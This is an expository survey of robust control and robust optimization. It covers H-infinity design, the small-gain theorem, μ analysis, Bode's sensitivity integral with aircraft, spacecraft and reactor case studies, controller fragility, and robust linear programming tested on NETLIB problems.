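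Projection keeps the gains within a range the designer chooses in advance. This stops the slow drift as long as the limit is below 17, but that threshold depends on the fast dynamics that the design model leaves out. Rapid changes in the gains can also cause instability even within a safe range, as in the first simulation. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues later proved in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control* that a smooth form of projection gives robustness to unmodelled dynamics for linear plants whose states can all be measured. Doyle's counterexample to optimal control shows how much being able to measure every state can matter.

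Persistent excitation keeps the update law unchanged but varies the command enough to identify every gain. Without disturbances or model error, the gains then converge exponentially, which lets the system tolerate some of both. Rohrs and colleagues caution that the amount may be extremely small. The excitation must also be strong at low frequencies, since excitation at the wrong frequency destabilized their first simulation. It also continually disturbs a plant that the controller is meant to keep steady. Åström suggested instead monitoring the signals and, when they contain too little information, either switching adaptation off or adding a deliberate perturbation. He compared this to the common-sense rule of not fitting a model to bad data.

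Such repairs replaced the original guarantee of zero error with a weaker one. If the disturbances are bounded and the unmodelled dynamics are small enough, every signal in the loop stays bounded, and the average error stays within a limit that grows with both. These guarantees cover stability but not regret, which later researchers use to measure the performance lost while learning.

Rohrs and Åström disagreed about the cause of the failures, but on both accounts the designer must supply a bound on what the model leaves out, even though adaptation can replace knowledge of the plant's parameters. Åström's remedy, for example, requires a command that is slow compared with the unmodelled dynamics, so the designer must know roughly at what frequency those dynamics begin.

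## H-infinity control: designing for the worst disturbance, 1981 to the 1990s

Designers using optimal or adaptive control still needed to know roughly how wrong the model could be. H-infinity control makes that knowledge part of the design problem. The designer states a limit on the model's error at each frequency, then searches for a controller that keeps the loop stable for every error within the limit. The designer also judges performance by the worst disturbance instead of the average one.

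### From average to worst-case amplification

In *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity* (1981), George Zames of McGill University objected that LQG and related methods assume one known power spectrum, which fixes how much of the disturbance lies at each frequency. Engineers often know only that the disturbance belongs to some set. Audio equipment, for instance, has to handle narrow-band signals anywhere between 20 Hz and 20 kHz. Zames proposed choosing the controller that minimizes the largest amplification of any disturbance in the set.

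The two objectives correspond to two ways of measuring the size of a stable linear system G:

- The H2 norm is the square root of (1/2π) ∫ trace[G(jω)\*G(jω)] dω. It equals the root-mean-square output when the input is white noise, which has equal power at all frequencies. LQG design minimizes this norm.
- The H-infinity norm, written ‖G‖∞, is the highest value over all frequencies ω of the largest singular value of G(jω). With one input and one output, it is the peak of the frequency response |G(jω)|.

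Kwakernaak's *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization* (1993) explains why a peak in frequency is also a worst case over disturbances. The energy of a signal v is ∫v(t)² dt. Among all inputs with finite energy, the largest ratio of output energy to input energy is ‖G‖∞². Concentrating the input's energy around the peak frequency brings the ratio as close to this value as desired.

For a vibrating structure with the response 1/(s² + 2ζs + 1), cutting the damping ζ from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the H2 norm from 0.71 to 2.24, a factor of about three, and the H-infinity norm from 1.15 to 10, a factor of about nine. Lower damping makes the resonance peak taller and narrower. The H-infinity norm is the height of that peak, whereas the H2 norm averages over all frequencies and so rises less when the peak is narrow.

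Zames's second reason for the change mattered more for robustness. When two systems act in series, the H-infinity norm of the combination is at most the product of their separate norms. The H2 norm lacks this property, so a small average response in each part does not guarantee a small one in the whole. An error in a feedback loop passes through the same components repeatedly, and the product rule makes it possible to bound the result. Zames wanted a measure that could handle systems in series, and he did not claim that worst-case sets describe uncertainty more faithfully than probabilities do.

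### The small-gain theorem

Zames and Irwin Sandberg had developed the main tool for this, the small-gain theorem, in the 1960s while working on nonlinear systems. According to the theorem, a feedback loop made of two stable systems G and Δ is itself stable if ‖G‖∞ · ‖Δ‖∞ < 1. Under this condition, a signal shrinks each time it goes around the loop, so the sum of its contributions from all the passes is finite.

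To apply the theorem to model error, let L be the loop gain in the design model, meaning the combined response of controller and plant. Suppose the real loop gain is L(1 + ΔW). The designer chooses W(jω) to bound the relative error at frequency ω, and Δ can be any stable system with ‖Δ‖∞ ≤ 1. The robust-stability test then takes three steps:

1. The real loop is at the edge of instability when 1 + L(1 + ΔW) = 0 at some frequency.
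2. Write H for L/(1 + L), which engineers call the complementary sensitivity. The left-hand side then factors into (1 + L)(1 + ΔWH).
3. The factor 1 + L is never zero, because the controller stabilizes the design model. The other factor can be zero only if |WH| is at least 1 somewhere. If ‖WH‖∞ < 1, no permitted error can destabilize the loop.

The argument requires the real plant to have as many unstable modes as the model. The test is also necessary for this set of errors, because if |WH| reaches 1 at some frequency, some permitted Δ has the right phase to sustain an oscillation there. In *Robust and optimal control*, Doyle (1996) credits robust control with adding this converse to the older theorem, an addition that prompted much of the later research on conservatism.

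### A worked example: an unmodelled delay

A tank's level, for example, is the integral of its inflow, so it responds to inflow as 1/s. A controller corrects the level with gain k, so L = k/s and H = k/(s + k). The design model omits a valve delay of T seconds.

A delay changes the plant's response by the relative amount e^(−jωT) − 1, which has magnitude at most ωT. With ωT as the error bound, |WH| = ωTk/√(ω² + k²). This rises towards kT as the frequency increases, so the test guarantees stability for gains up to k = 1/T.

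The true limit is higher. The integrator adds a lag of 90 degrees and the delay adds ωT radians, which together reach 180 degrees at ω = π/(2T). The loop gain has magnitude k/ω, so it equals 1 at that frequency when k = π/(2T), which is the stability limit. For T = 0.1 s, the test guarantees stability only up to a gain of 10, but the loop remains stable up to 15.7. A designer who relies on the test gives up about 36% of the usable gain.

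Most of this conservatism comes from the error bound, ωT, which grows without limit as frequency rises. The exact size of the relative error is 2|sin(ωT/2)|, which never exceeds 2. Repeating the test with the exact size extends the guarantee to a gain of 14.8. The remaining 6% is lost because the test ignores the error's phase. A delay has a definite phase at each frequency, but the set includes errors of the same size with any phase.

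Still, the test is correct for the original set. The plant (1 − 0.1s)/s also satisfies the bound ωT, and its loop becomes unstable once k exceeds 10. Usable gain is lost because the test also covers plants like this one, although the only real danger is a delay.

The designer loses less gain when the real error more closely resembles the worst one in the set. The plant that Rohrs and colleagues used against adaptive control has two unmodelled fast modes. If the bound equals the exact size of these missing dynamics, the test guarantees stability for fixed feedback gains up to 17.0, almost exactly the true limit. But Kwakernaak warns that when one physical parameter varies over a wide range, a bound large enough to cover the variation also admits many plants that could never occur. He considers this kind of test best suited to high-frequency unmodelled dynamics.

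### Weights

Robust stability alone is a poor objective. If the plant is stable and stays stable under every expected error, a controller that does nothing gives H = 0, the best possible result. The designer therefore adds a requirement on the sensitivity S = 1/(1 + L), the factor by which feedback multiplies a disturbance at the output. If S is 0.1 at some frequency, feedback removes 90% of the disturbance there.

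Zames proved that the peak of S is always at least 1, because the response of any physical plant fades at high frequencies and feedback stops having an effect, so minimizing the peak directly achieves nothing. His solution was to multiply S by a weight W₁ that is large at the frequencies where disturbances matter. If ‖W₁S‖∞ < 1, then |S| is below 1/|W₁| at every frequency, so the designer can draw the desired limit on |S| and use its reciprocal as the weight. MIT OpenCourseWare equivalently describes the weight as a filter that turns an arbitrary bounded-energy signal into a realistic disturbance, usually one that varies slowly.

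Since S + H = 1, S and H cannot both be small at the same frequency. The usual compromise is to make S small at low frequencies, where disturbances are strong and the model is good, and H small at high frequencies, where the model is poor. Bode's integral, a result from the 1940s, limits this compromise further.

Model error also worsens performance before it causes instability. The real sensitivity is S/(1 + ΔWH), which can be as large as |S|/(1 − |WH|). For the tank with k = 5 and a delay of 0.1 s, the design model predicts that feedback leaves 19.6% of a disturbance at 1 radian per second. The worst plant in the set would leave 21.7%, and the tank with its real delay leaves 20.0%. To meet the requirement on S for every plant in the set, the designer needs |W₁S| + |WH| < 1 at every frequency.

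Kwakernaak worked through the whole procedure for a plant with the nominal transfer function 1/s². The real plant is g/(s²(1 + sθ)), where the gain g may differ from 1 and θ is the time constant of an unmodelled lag. He treated the gain error as a low-frequency uncertainty and the lag as a high-frequency one. He aimed for a closed-loop bandwidth of 1 radian per second, so he expected the loop to tolerate θ up to about 1. His controller has a single state. With g = 1, the loop is stable for θ up to 1.18, and with no lag it is stable for any positive g.

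### Two Riccati equations and a search

The first general method for computing H-infinity controllers appeared in 1984. It required solving several Riccati equations of increasing size and often produced controllers with far more states than the plant. Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, reduced the number of equations to two, as in LQG. Their controller has as many states as the plant and its weights combined.

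The method does not minimize the norm directly. The designer picks a bound γ and asks whether any controller can keep the norm from disturbances w to errors z below it. Such a controller exists if three conditions hold:

1. The Riccati equation for control has a stabilizing solution X that is not negative.
2. The Riccati equation for estimation has a stabilizing solution Y that is not negative.
3. The largest eigenvalue of XY is less than γ².

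If all three hold, the designer lowers γ and tries again. If any fails, the designer raises it. A computer can find the smallest achievable γ this way to any desired accuracy. As γ tends to infinity, the controller approaches the LQG controller.

The equations are those of a two-player game in which one player chooses the control signal to minimize ∫(|z|² − γ²|w|²) dt and the opponent chooses the disturbance to maximize it. Kwakernaak describes the opponent as nature. Subtracting γ²|w|² penalizes the opponent for the disturbance's energy, and if the opponent cannot make the integral positive, the amplification is at most γ. Safonov and Fan point out that Mageirou and Ho had solved a version of this game in 1977, before H-infinity control had a name, and that others rediscovered the solution ten years later. The controller of Doyle and colleagues contains a model of the plant, as an LQG controller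 does, but the model includes an estimate of the worst-case disturbance.

For a small plant, the whole calculation fits on a page. Let ẋ = u + w₁ and y = x + w₂, and let the errors z consist of x and u. Both Riccati equations reduce to X²(1 − 1/γ²) = 1, so X and Y both equal γ/√(γ² − 1). The third condition then requires γ² > 2, so no controller can reduce the amplification below √2, or about 1.41. With γ = 2 and a perfect measurement of x, the worst-case disturbance w₁ is 0.29x, which pushes the state away from the target in proportion to its distance from it.

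In the table, the controller is u = −Ky. The average cost is the mean of x² + u² when both disturbances are white noise of intensity 1.

| Bound γ | K | Largest amplification | Average cost | Delay tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LQG) | 1/(s + 2) | 2.41 | 2.00 | 2.7 s |
| 2 | 2/(s + 2.60) | 1.84 | 2.38 | 1.7 s |
| 1.5 | 9/(s + 7.45) | 1.50 | 7.12 | 1.2 s |
| 1.41 (limit) | 1.41 | 1.41 | infinite | 1.1 s |

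Here, a moderate bound of γ = 2 reduces the worst amplification by 24% and raises the average cost by only 19%. The last reductions in γ raise the average cost far more, as the last steps did in loop transfer recovery. At the limit, the controller is a constant gain that passes sensor noise of every frequency straight to the actuator, so white noise makes the average cost infinite.

By the small-gain theorem, a lower peak lets the loop tolerate a larger unknown system connecting z back to w, but it does not guarantee that the loop tolerates more delay. The last column shows that the controllers with lower peaks, which react faster, tolerate less delay here than the LQG controller. A designer who expects delay has to include it in the problem, with a weight that grows with frequency as in the tank example.

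Designing against an adversary can also seem a strange way to treat noise, because a real gust is not tuned to the frequency at which the aircraft responds most. Doyle largely accepts this criticism, writing that robust stability was the main motive for H-infinity methods and that "we compromised on performance to get one norm" for both noise and model error. Researchers then tried to undo the compromise by measuring noise with the H2 norm and model error with the H-infinity norm. Paganini (1995), in *Robust ℋ2 Performance*, derived tests for average performance under the worst model error that are about as easy to compute as those for H-infinity performance. These tests analyse a given controller, and Doyle noted in 1996 that some questions about how to design one remained open.

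### The structured singular value

A real system usually has several separate sources of error, such as an uncertain gain in one actuator and a neglected vibration in another. Collecting them into one block Δ makes the small-gain test easy to apply, but the test then allows for errors that connect unrelated parts of the system. The structured singular value, μ, excludes these connections. At each frequency, it is 1 divided by the size of the smallest error that has the correct structure and destabilizes the loop.

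Suppose there are two errors, δ₁ and δ₂. The signal entering δ₁ is 5 times the output of δ₂, and the signal entering δ₂ is 0.05 times the output of δ₁. The only loop passes through both errors and has gain 5 × 0.05 × δ₁δ₂ = 0.25δ₁δ₂. This reaches 1 when both errors have size 2, so μ is 0.5. The ordinary small-gain test uses the largest singular value of the connections, 5, and so guarantees stability only for errors below 0.2. The limit is this low because the test also covers an error of size 0.2 that takes the signal entering δ₁ and returns it at the output of δ₂, which would close a loop with gain 1. If no such path exists physically, the small-gain test understates the tolerance by a factor of ten.

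Engineers usually estimate μ by changing the units of the signals. Multiplying the signals at δ₁ by 0.1 changes the gains of 5 and 0.05 to 0.5 each without changing the physical system, and the small-gain test then gives the right answer. Safonov and Fan report that Doyle proved in 1982 that the best rescaling gives the exact value of μ for up to three complex uncertainties. Safonov and Doyle then showed that finding the best rescaling is a convex problem. With more uncertainties, the rescaled test can still be conservative, and computing μ exactly is intractable in general. Doyle, Wall and Stein also found in 1982 that a performance requirement can be treated as an additional, fictitious uncertainty, so a single μ test can cover both stability and performance.

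### Use in flight

Early H-infinity controllers were awkward to use in aircraft. According to the book *Flight Control Systems*, they had many states, and it was unclear how to adjust them as flight conditions changed. A British research programme addressed both problems with a Harrier jump jet. Hyde and Glover (1993), in *Taking H control into flight*, designed a control law for the aircraft's longitudinal motion, with gain scheduling and provisions for actuators reaching their limits, and pilots tried it in a simulator. Hyde, Glover and Shanks (1995), in *VSTOL first flight on an H∞ control law*, reported successful flight tests on the Defence Research Agency's Harrier at Bedford. They concluded that the method was practical for systems with many inputs and outputs, but described shorter design times and better robustness as potential benefits rather than measured gains over the existing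 control law.

The best-documented case in space is Rosetta, the European probe that reached a comet in 2014. *Systematic design methods of robust and structured controllers for satellites* (Falcoz, Pittet et al., 2015) describes how Airbus redesigned the probe's orbit controller. In 2011, shortly before a 31-month hibernation, Rosetta turned unexpectedly during a manoeuvre and went into safe mode. Engineers traced the problem to one thruster that had lost 7.4% of its efficiency, which produced torques the controller could not compensate for. The onboard controller had a fixed form, with five second-order filters in parallel for each axis, so a standard H-infinity controller would not fit.

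Airbus used a program called hinfstruct, which minimizes the H-infinity norm among controllers whose form the engineer specifies. Fixing the form makes the problem non-convex, so the program may miss the best solution, but the resulting controller can run on existing hardware. The new design allowed for thrust 30% below its level at launch, the further 7.4% loss, and thruster misalignments of up to 0.4 degrees. Engineers completed it in March 2014 and uploaded it in May, just before the braking manoeuvres began. The lander Philae touched down on the comet that November.

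Apkarian, Noll and Falcoz claim in *How We Saved the Rosetta Mission* that hinfstruct rescued the mission after Airbus had failed to find a solution with its own tools. Apkarian and Noll invented the method behind hinfstruct, so they have an interest in this account. The Airbus engineers wrote more modestly that the redesign contributed to the mission's success, and they still used their own tool to refine the solutions for constraints that hinfstruct could not handle. Airbus has also used hinfstruct for three telecommunications satellites and the BepiColombo probe. In *Structured H∞ and LPV Control Design for the VEGA Launch Vehicle*, Navarro-Tapia, Marcos and colleagues (2017) list further flown applications on the French satellite Microscope and in piloted aircraft tests. They propose the same approach for the VEGA rocket, mainly to reduce the tuning that engineers do before each mission.

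### Judgement in the weights

The most common objection to H-infinity control is that its guarantees depend on weights that engineers choose by judgement. An optimal controller for badly chosen weights may be useless, and a designer can keep adjusting the weights until the controller looks right. Kaminer, Khargonekar and Robel, who presented an H-infinity autopilot design from Boeing in 1989, called converting specifications into an H-infinity problem "the most interesting and difficult step".

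Defenders of H-infinity control can reply that LQG also requires judgement, in choosing the matrices Q and R, and that H-infinity weights have a more direct meaning. The weight on S is the reciprocal of a performance limit, which an engineer can compare with the specification. Engineers can get the error bound W from measurements by recording the plant's frequency response under different conditions, calculating how far each recording departs from the model, and choosing a W that lies above all the departures. Kwakernaak also gives rules for choosing weights that meet common requirements, such as rejecting constant disturbances or making the controller's response fall off at high frequencies.

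This reply lets others inspect the judgement, but measurements cover only the conditions the engineers tried. Airbus had already used H-infinity methods for Rosetta's original orbit controller in 2004. That controller could not handle the faulty thruster seven years later, so the engineers had to enlarge the uncertainty set and redesign the controller.

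## What feedback cannot remove: Bode's integral and fragile robust controllers, 1985–2003

The weights in an H-infinity design let an engineer choose the frequencies at which feedback suppresses disturbances. But Hendrik Bode showed in the 1940s that a loop that reduces disturbances at some frequencies must amplify them at others. This limit applies to every linear controller, whatever the design method.

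### Bode's integral

The limit concerns the sensitivity function, S = 1/(1 + L), where L is the loop gain. At frequencies where |S| is 1.5, feedback makes a disturbance at the output 50% larger. The sensitivity function also measures how close the loop is to instability, because 1/|S| is the distance between L and −1, the value at which an oscillation sustains itself. If |S| peaks at 2, L comes within 0.5 of −1, which guarantees a phase margin of only 29 degrees.

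Bode's integral adds up the logarithm of |S| over all frequencies:

∫₀^∞ ln|S(jω)| dω = π Σ Re(pᵢ)

The sum on the right is over the unstable poles pᵢ of L, the modes of the plant or controller that grow without feedback, and Re(pᵢ) is each mode's growth rate. Bode's original result was for stable systems, and Jim Freudenberg and Douglas Looze presented the version for unstable ones in 1983. Grauer's *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral* gives the conditions: the loop must have one input and one output, L must fall off at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies, and the closed loop must be stable.

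The logarithm is negative at frequencies where feedback helps and positive where it does harm. If nothing in the loop is unstable on its own, the integral is zero, so the negative and positive areas are equal. If the plant is unstable, the positive area is larger by π times the sum of the growth rates of its unstable modes.

The tank in the discussion of H-infinity control has a level that is the integral of its inflow. If its valve has a lag of 0.1 seconds instead of the delay, the loop is L = k/(s(1 + 0.1s)). With a gain k of 5, feedback leaves 20% of a disturbance at 1 radian per second but amplifies everything above 5 radians per second, by a factor of up to 1.27. Doubling the gain leaves 10% at 1 radian per second but raises the peak amplification to 1.47. The area of reduction grows from 4.9 to 8.5, and the area of amplification grows by the same amount.

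Without the lag, L would be k/s and |S| would be below 1 at every frequency. The theorem does not cover that loop because its gain falls off only as 1/ω, but real valves and sensors always add some lag. Digital controllers are subject to the same kind of limit. In *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019) derive the discrete-time version, in which the total again depends on the unstable poles.

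### Limited bandwidth and the X-29

Although the integral extends over an unlimited range of frequencies, nearly all of the reduction and amplification must fit below a limit that Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, calls the available bandwidth. Above it, real hardware is too unpredictable for the engineer to do more than make sure the loop's response dies away quickly. Designers therefore cannot make the amplification harmless by spreading it thinly over all frequencies, as Stein argued in his 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable*. In the published version, Stein (2003) explains that a thin layer of amplification requires L to follow a precise curve, nearly a circle of radius 1 centred on −1, over a wide range of frequencies.

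Balancing a stick on one hand shows the effect. A stick with all its mass at the top falls at a rate of √(g/length), where g is gravitational acceleration. Stein puts a person's available bandwidth at 10 to 15 radians per second. If the person spreads the amplification evenly over 12 radians per second, |S| is 2.3 for a one-metre stick and 4.5 for a 30-centimetre one, which is high enough that a small error in the person's response would drop the shorter stick.

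Stein applied the same reasoning to the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that flew from 1984 to 1992. In some flight conditions it had an unstable pole at 6 radians per second, so without control an error in pitch would double about every 0.12 seconds. He took the available bandwidth Ωₐ to be 40 radians per second, and the frequency Ω₁ up to which the aircraft needed good control to be 3. The calculation has three steps:

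1. Assume that |S| rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁, stays at a peak value M up to Ωₐ, and equals 1 beyond that.
2. The integral is then Ω₁(ln M − 1) + (Ωₐ − Ω₁) ln M.
3. Setting this equal to πp, where p is the unstable pole, gives ln M = (πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ. With Stein's numbers, M is 1.73.

A peak of 1.73 guarantees a phase margin of 34 degrees, while the military specification required 45. Stein then constructed a realistic loop with nearly this shape, and its largest phase margin was 35 degrees. The loop's frequency response closely matched the one engineers measured in flight. Several design teams had used modern optimization methods and argued for years about why none could meet the specification. The X-29 flew only because the programme granted it an exemption.

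The integral does not prove Stein's conclusion that no acceptable controller existed, because the peak of |S| sets only a lower limit on the phase margin. One of the X-29 models that Grauer examined has a peak of 1.8 and a margin of 45 degrees. But at the most unstable conditions he examined, with a pole just above 5, the margin was again about 35 degrees.

Grauer, who works at NASA, also corrects Stein's explanation for the available bandwidth of 40 radians per second. Stein attributed it to fuselage bending and the computers' sampling rate. According to NASA's records, the bending started at about 70 radians per second and the sampling was fast enough. The main limit came from the actuators, and the control law had raised it from about 25 to 40. The available bandwidth therefore depends partly on the controller, contrary to what Stein said. When Grauer applied the formula to the X-59, NASA's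 quiet supersonic aircraft, an estimate based on the hardware alone was too optimistic. He considers the method useful for understanding the limits but too imprecise for design.

### Actuators that reach their limits

Bode's integral assumes that actuators can deliver whatever the controller commands. Real actuators have a maximum force and speed, and Stein stresses that these limits make any stabilization of an unstable plant local. If a disturbance pushes the plant so far that full control effort cannot reverse its motion, no controller can bring it back.

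A prototype of the Saab Gripen fighter crashed on landing in February 1989 after its control surfaces reached their maximum speed and the aircraft began to oscillate. The actuators that move these surfaces can follow small, fast commands but not large, fast ones, so the available bandwidth shrinks when the aircraft needs large corrections. Saab redesigned the control laws, but a second Gripen crashed in 1993 for similar reasons, and Saab then redesigned them again, this time successfully.

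Stein's most serious example was the Chernobyl reactor, which exploded in April 1986. At low power, more steam in its cooling tubes strengthened the nuclear reaction, which made more steam. Rules prohibited sustained operation below 700 megawatts, but no hardware enforced them. On the night of the accident, an operator forgot to engage a mode that held the power steady, and the power fell to 30 megawatts. The operators brought it back to 200 by withdrawing control rods. To hold it there, they withdrew more, until only six to eight rods remained in the reactor, although the rules required at least 30. They also switched off automatic shutdown circuits. When they began a planned test by cutting the steam to a turbine, steam built up in the reactor. The power controller inserted all three available banks of rods at full speed, but they were too weak and too slow, and the power rose to an estimated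 100 times the reactor's rating.

Stein estimates the Chernobyl reactor's unstable pole at 1.5 to 2 radians per second, at most a third of the X-29's. With fast, strong actuators, an instability this slow would allow good margins, so the accident is better evidence for the danger of limited actuators than for Bode's integral. Stein admits his reading of the accident is simplified. He based it on a 1986 seminar that predated later findings about the design of the control rods.

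### Fragile controllers

Robust design guards against errors in the plant model, but it usually assumes that engineers will build the controller exactly as calculated. In practice, computers round numbers and electronic components vary. Keel and Bhattacharyya (1997), in *Robust, fragile, or optimal?*, showed by examples that H-infinity and other optimal methods can produce controllers that destabilize the loop when their coefficients change very slightly.

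P. M. Mäkilä replied in *Comments on "Robust, fragile, or optimal?"* (1998) that the problem was well known, that the examples were poor, and that a different objective or implementation would solve it. Keel and Bhattacharyya disagreed on every point in a response published with his comment. Moreira and Basilio recalculated the examples in *Fragility problem revisited* (2007) and found that the causes differed.

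In the most extreme example, a controller for a magnetic suspension, the measurement method exaggerated the problem. The controller has 14 coefficients, ranging in size from about 1,500 to 8 × 10¹⁷. Keel and Bhattacharyya divided the smallest destabilizing change by the combined size of all 14 and concluded that the loop tolerated errors of only 1.5 × 10⁻¹³ percent. But that change falls almost entirely on the smallest coefficient, reducing it by 80%. If every coefficient can vary by the same percentage, the loop tolerates errors of up to 6.58%.

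Another controller really was fragile. Its designers had maximized how far the gain could rise before the loop became unstable, and achieved a factor of 3.5. However, a 0.08% fall in gain also made the loop unstable, and the phase margin was 0.17 degrees. Mäkilä found a numerical error in this controller, but the corrected version still fails if the gain falls by 0.35%. Moreira and Basilio blame the objective, since maximizing the margin for gain increases left the loop close to instability if the gain fell. Minimizing the peak of |S| instead gave a simpler controller that tolerates a 25% fall or a 50% rise in gain, and errors of 14% in its coefficients.

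The phase margin of this better controller is still only 19 degrees because the plant has an unstable pole at 2 and a zero at 1. Such a zero is typical of a plant that first responds in the wrong direction. Stein's lecture begins with the rule that S must equal 0 at every such pole and 1 at every such zero. For this plant, the two conditions force the peak of |S| to be at least (2 + 1)/(2 − 1) = 3 for any controller, and a peak of 3 guarantees a phase margin of 19 degrees.

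Mäkilä's point about implementation matters when coefficients interact. A controller with four poles at −1 has the denominator s⁴ + 4s³ + 6s² + 4s + 1. A 0.01% error in the last coefficient moves all four poles by 0.1, or 10% of their distance from zero. If the engineer builds the same controller as four simple stages in series, a 0.01% error in one stage moves one pole by 0.01%. Whidborne, Istepanian and Wu (2001), in *Reduction of controller fragility by pole sensitivity minimization*, give a method for choosing a less sensitive form. However, a better form cannot increase a phase margin of 0.17 degrees, because rearranging the controller leaves L unchanged.

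The examples are therefore a warning about badly chosen objectives more than about H-infinity methods as such. Keel and Bhattacharyya themselves observed that fragility usually appears as very poor gain and phase margins, so a routine check of those margins will usually catch it. Implementation remains a weak point. Chur, Berger and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Control Equations*, note that robot controllers often come from continuous-time designs but run as discrete-time software, and that developers often overlook the resulting complications.

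### Is fragility conserved?

In *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity*, Csete and Doyle (2002) use Bode's integral to make a claim about complex systems in general. They define fragility as log|S|, so total fragility is zero for a stable plant, and any robustness at one frequency requires equal fragility elsewhere. They demonstrate this on a model with a single controller, then argue that the same trade-off helps to explain why organisms, aircraft and the internet are "robust yet fragile", withstanding common disturbances but suffering rare cascading failures. Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson had already made a related argument with forest-fire models. In 2021, the Commonwealth Cyber Initiative advertised a talk by Doyle on "systemic fragilities" in energy, transport, legal and social systems.

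The theorem does apply to many individual loops inside infrastructure. Csete and Doyle mention the controllers that regulate frequency and voltage at about 3,000 power plants on the US grid. But even in a single loop, feedback can reduce the total damage from disturbances, because the theorem conserves a different quantity. Suppose the tank with a gain of 10 is subject to a disturbance of size 1 at 1 radian per second and another of size 0.1 at the frequency where |S| peaks. Feedback enlarges the second by 47% but reduces the combined root-mean-square disturbance by 82%. Csete and Doyle accept this, and advise placing the fragility where it is tolerable and uncertainty is small.

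Engineers can similarly shift sensitivity from one component to another. Khammash's *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness* (2016) describes the feedback amplifier, whose overall gain hardly changes when the gain of its active part varies by large factors. In exchange, a 1% error in either of two resistors changes the overall gain by about 0.9%. This is worthwhile because precise resistors are much easier to make than precise high-gain amplifiers.

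Nobody has defined a total fragility that the theorem would hold constant for a whole power grid or supply chain. Lines fail, operators make mistakes and equipment switches off at thresholds, and a linear model with one input and one output doesn't describe these events. Csete and Doyle write only that such trade-offs "presumably" constrain evolution. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to a theory of networks. It shows that large networks cannot be both highly robust to changes in their connections and highly efficient at responding to inputs or transmitting information. The result still requires linear dynamics, and it trades robustness for performance, not for fragility somewhere else.

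The conservation claim is harder to defend for redundancy. A second power line protects against the loss of the first and mainly costs money. Csete and Doyle leave redundancy out of their discussion because they consider it already well understood. Stein's account gives the conservation claim some support, because backup channels need extra logic to decide which of them to trust, and a design error common to all of them can disable them all. The X-29 therefore carried three analogue backup channels alongside its three digital ones. These examples make "robust yet fragile" a useful warning about where to look for failures, but they do not show that every gain in robustness must create an equal fragility.

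### Changing the plant and the hardware

Bode's integral limits what a controller can do with a given plant and given hardware, but engineers can change both. The table applies the X-29 formula to some alternatives.

| Change | Unstable pole | Available bandwidth | Peak of \|S\| | Guaranteed phase margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 40 | 1.73 | 34° |
| Good control only up to 1.5 rad/s | 6 | 40 | 1.66 | 35° |
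| Hardware twice as fast | 6 | 80 | 1.31 | 45° |
| Aircraft half as unstable | 3 | 40 | 1.36 | 43° |
| Faster hardware and a less unstable aircraft | 3 | 80 | 1.17 | 51° |

Faster hardware or a less unstable aircraft nearly eliminates the shortfall, but relaxing the controller's performance requirements hardly helps. Stein's rule of thumb is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole.

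An additional sensor can help by detecting a disturbance before it affects the output. Bode's integral applies to feedback, which responds only afterward. A flow meter upstream of the tank would let the controller start correcting for a surge before it arrives. The accuracy of the meter and the model would then limit the correction.

These changes also have drawbacks. The X-29's designers chose an unstable aircraft because stability requires a tail that pushes down, which adds weight and works against the wings' lift.

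## Robust optimization and the price of robustness, 1973–2004

Bode's integral applies to feedback loops, but many decisions are plans fixed in advance, such as a factory's production schedule. Errors in the nominal model cannot make a fixed plan unstable, but they can make it impossible to carry out, for example if it needs more machine hours than the factory has. Robust optimization protects a plan by keeping some resources in reserve. The profit the planner gives up under the nominal model is the price of robustness. Between 1973 and 2004, researchers found ways to lower this price by ignoring very unlikely combinations of errors.

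### Soyster's linear program

Linear programming finds quantities x₁, …, xₙ that give the highest profit or lowest cost while meeting constraints of the form a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ ≤ b. In a factory, xⱼ might be the number of units of product j, aⱼ the machine hours each unit takes, and b the hours available. The best plan usually uses up some resources completely, which leaves no slack if a unit takes longer than expected.

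Soyster (1973), in *Convex Programming with Set-Inclusive Constraints and Applications to Inexact Linear Programming*, required the plan to be feasible for every possible value of the coefficients. Suppose that each aⱼ may differ from its nominal value āⱼ by up to dⱼ. In the worst case every error goes against the planner at once, so the constraint becomes

Σ āⱼxⱼ + Σ dⱼ|xⱼ| ≤ b

The second sum is the reserve. The problem remains a linear program, so it is about as easy to solve as before. But the reserve covers the case in which every coefficient is at its worst at once, which is very unlikely when there are many coefficients with unrelated errors. Ben-Tal and Nemirovski called the model "extremely conservative" in *Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*. According to Nemirovski's *Lectures on Robust Convex Optimization* (2012), researchers ignored the whole idea for more than two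 decades, until about 1997.

The revived theory allows uncertainty sets of other shapes. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) lists three assumptions behind the theory's basic form. The planner fixes every decision before the true data are known, takes responsibility only for data inside the uncertainty set, and cannot tolerate any constraint violation when the data lie in that set. The last assumption suits a chemical plant, for example, where one stage cannot use more of a material than the previous stage has produced.

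### The NETLIB test

In *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000) tested how much small data errors matter in 90 problems from NETLIB, a public collection of linear programs. They treated simple fractions and all coefficients in equality constraints as exact. They treated the rest as uncertain, since numbers such as −8.598819 probably came from measurements or forecasts. They solved each problem with its nominal data and then changed the uncertain coefficients at random by up to 0.01%.

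In 13 of the 90 problems, the nominal solution then violated some constraint by more than 50% of its right-hand side. In six of these the violation exceeded 100%, and in one, PILOT4, it reached 210,000%.

Another constraint in PILOT4 shows how this can happen. At the nominal optimum, its uncertain terms add up to −104,935 and its one exact term is 104,958. Their total is 23.4, the minimum the constraint allows. If the uncertain coefficients are wrong by 0.1% in the worst direction, the total falls by 105, about 4.5 times the required amount. Random errors of up to 0.1% break the constraint half the time, and in 18% of cases the violation is more than 150% of the required amount.

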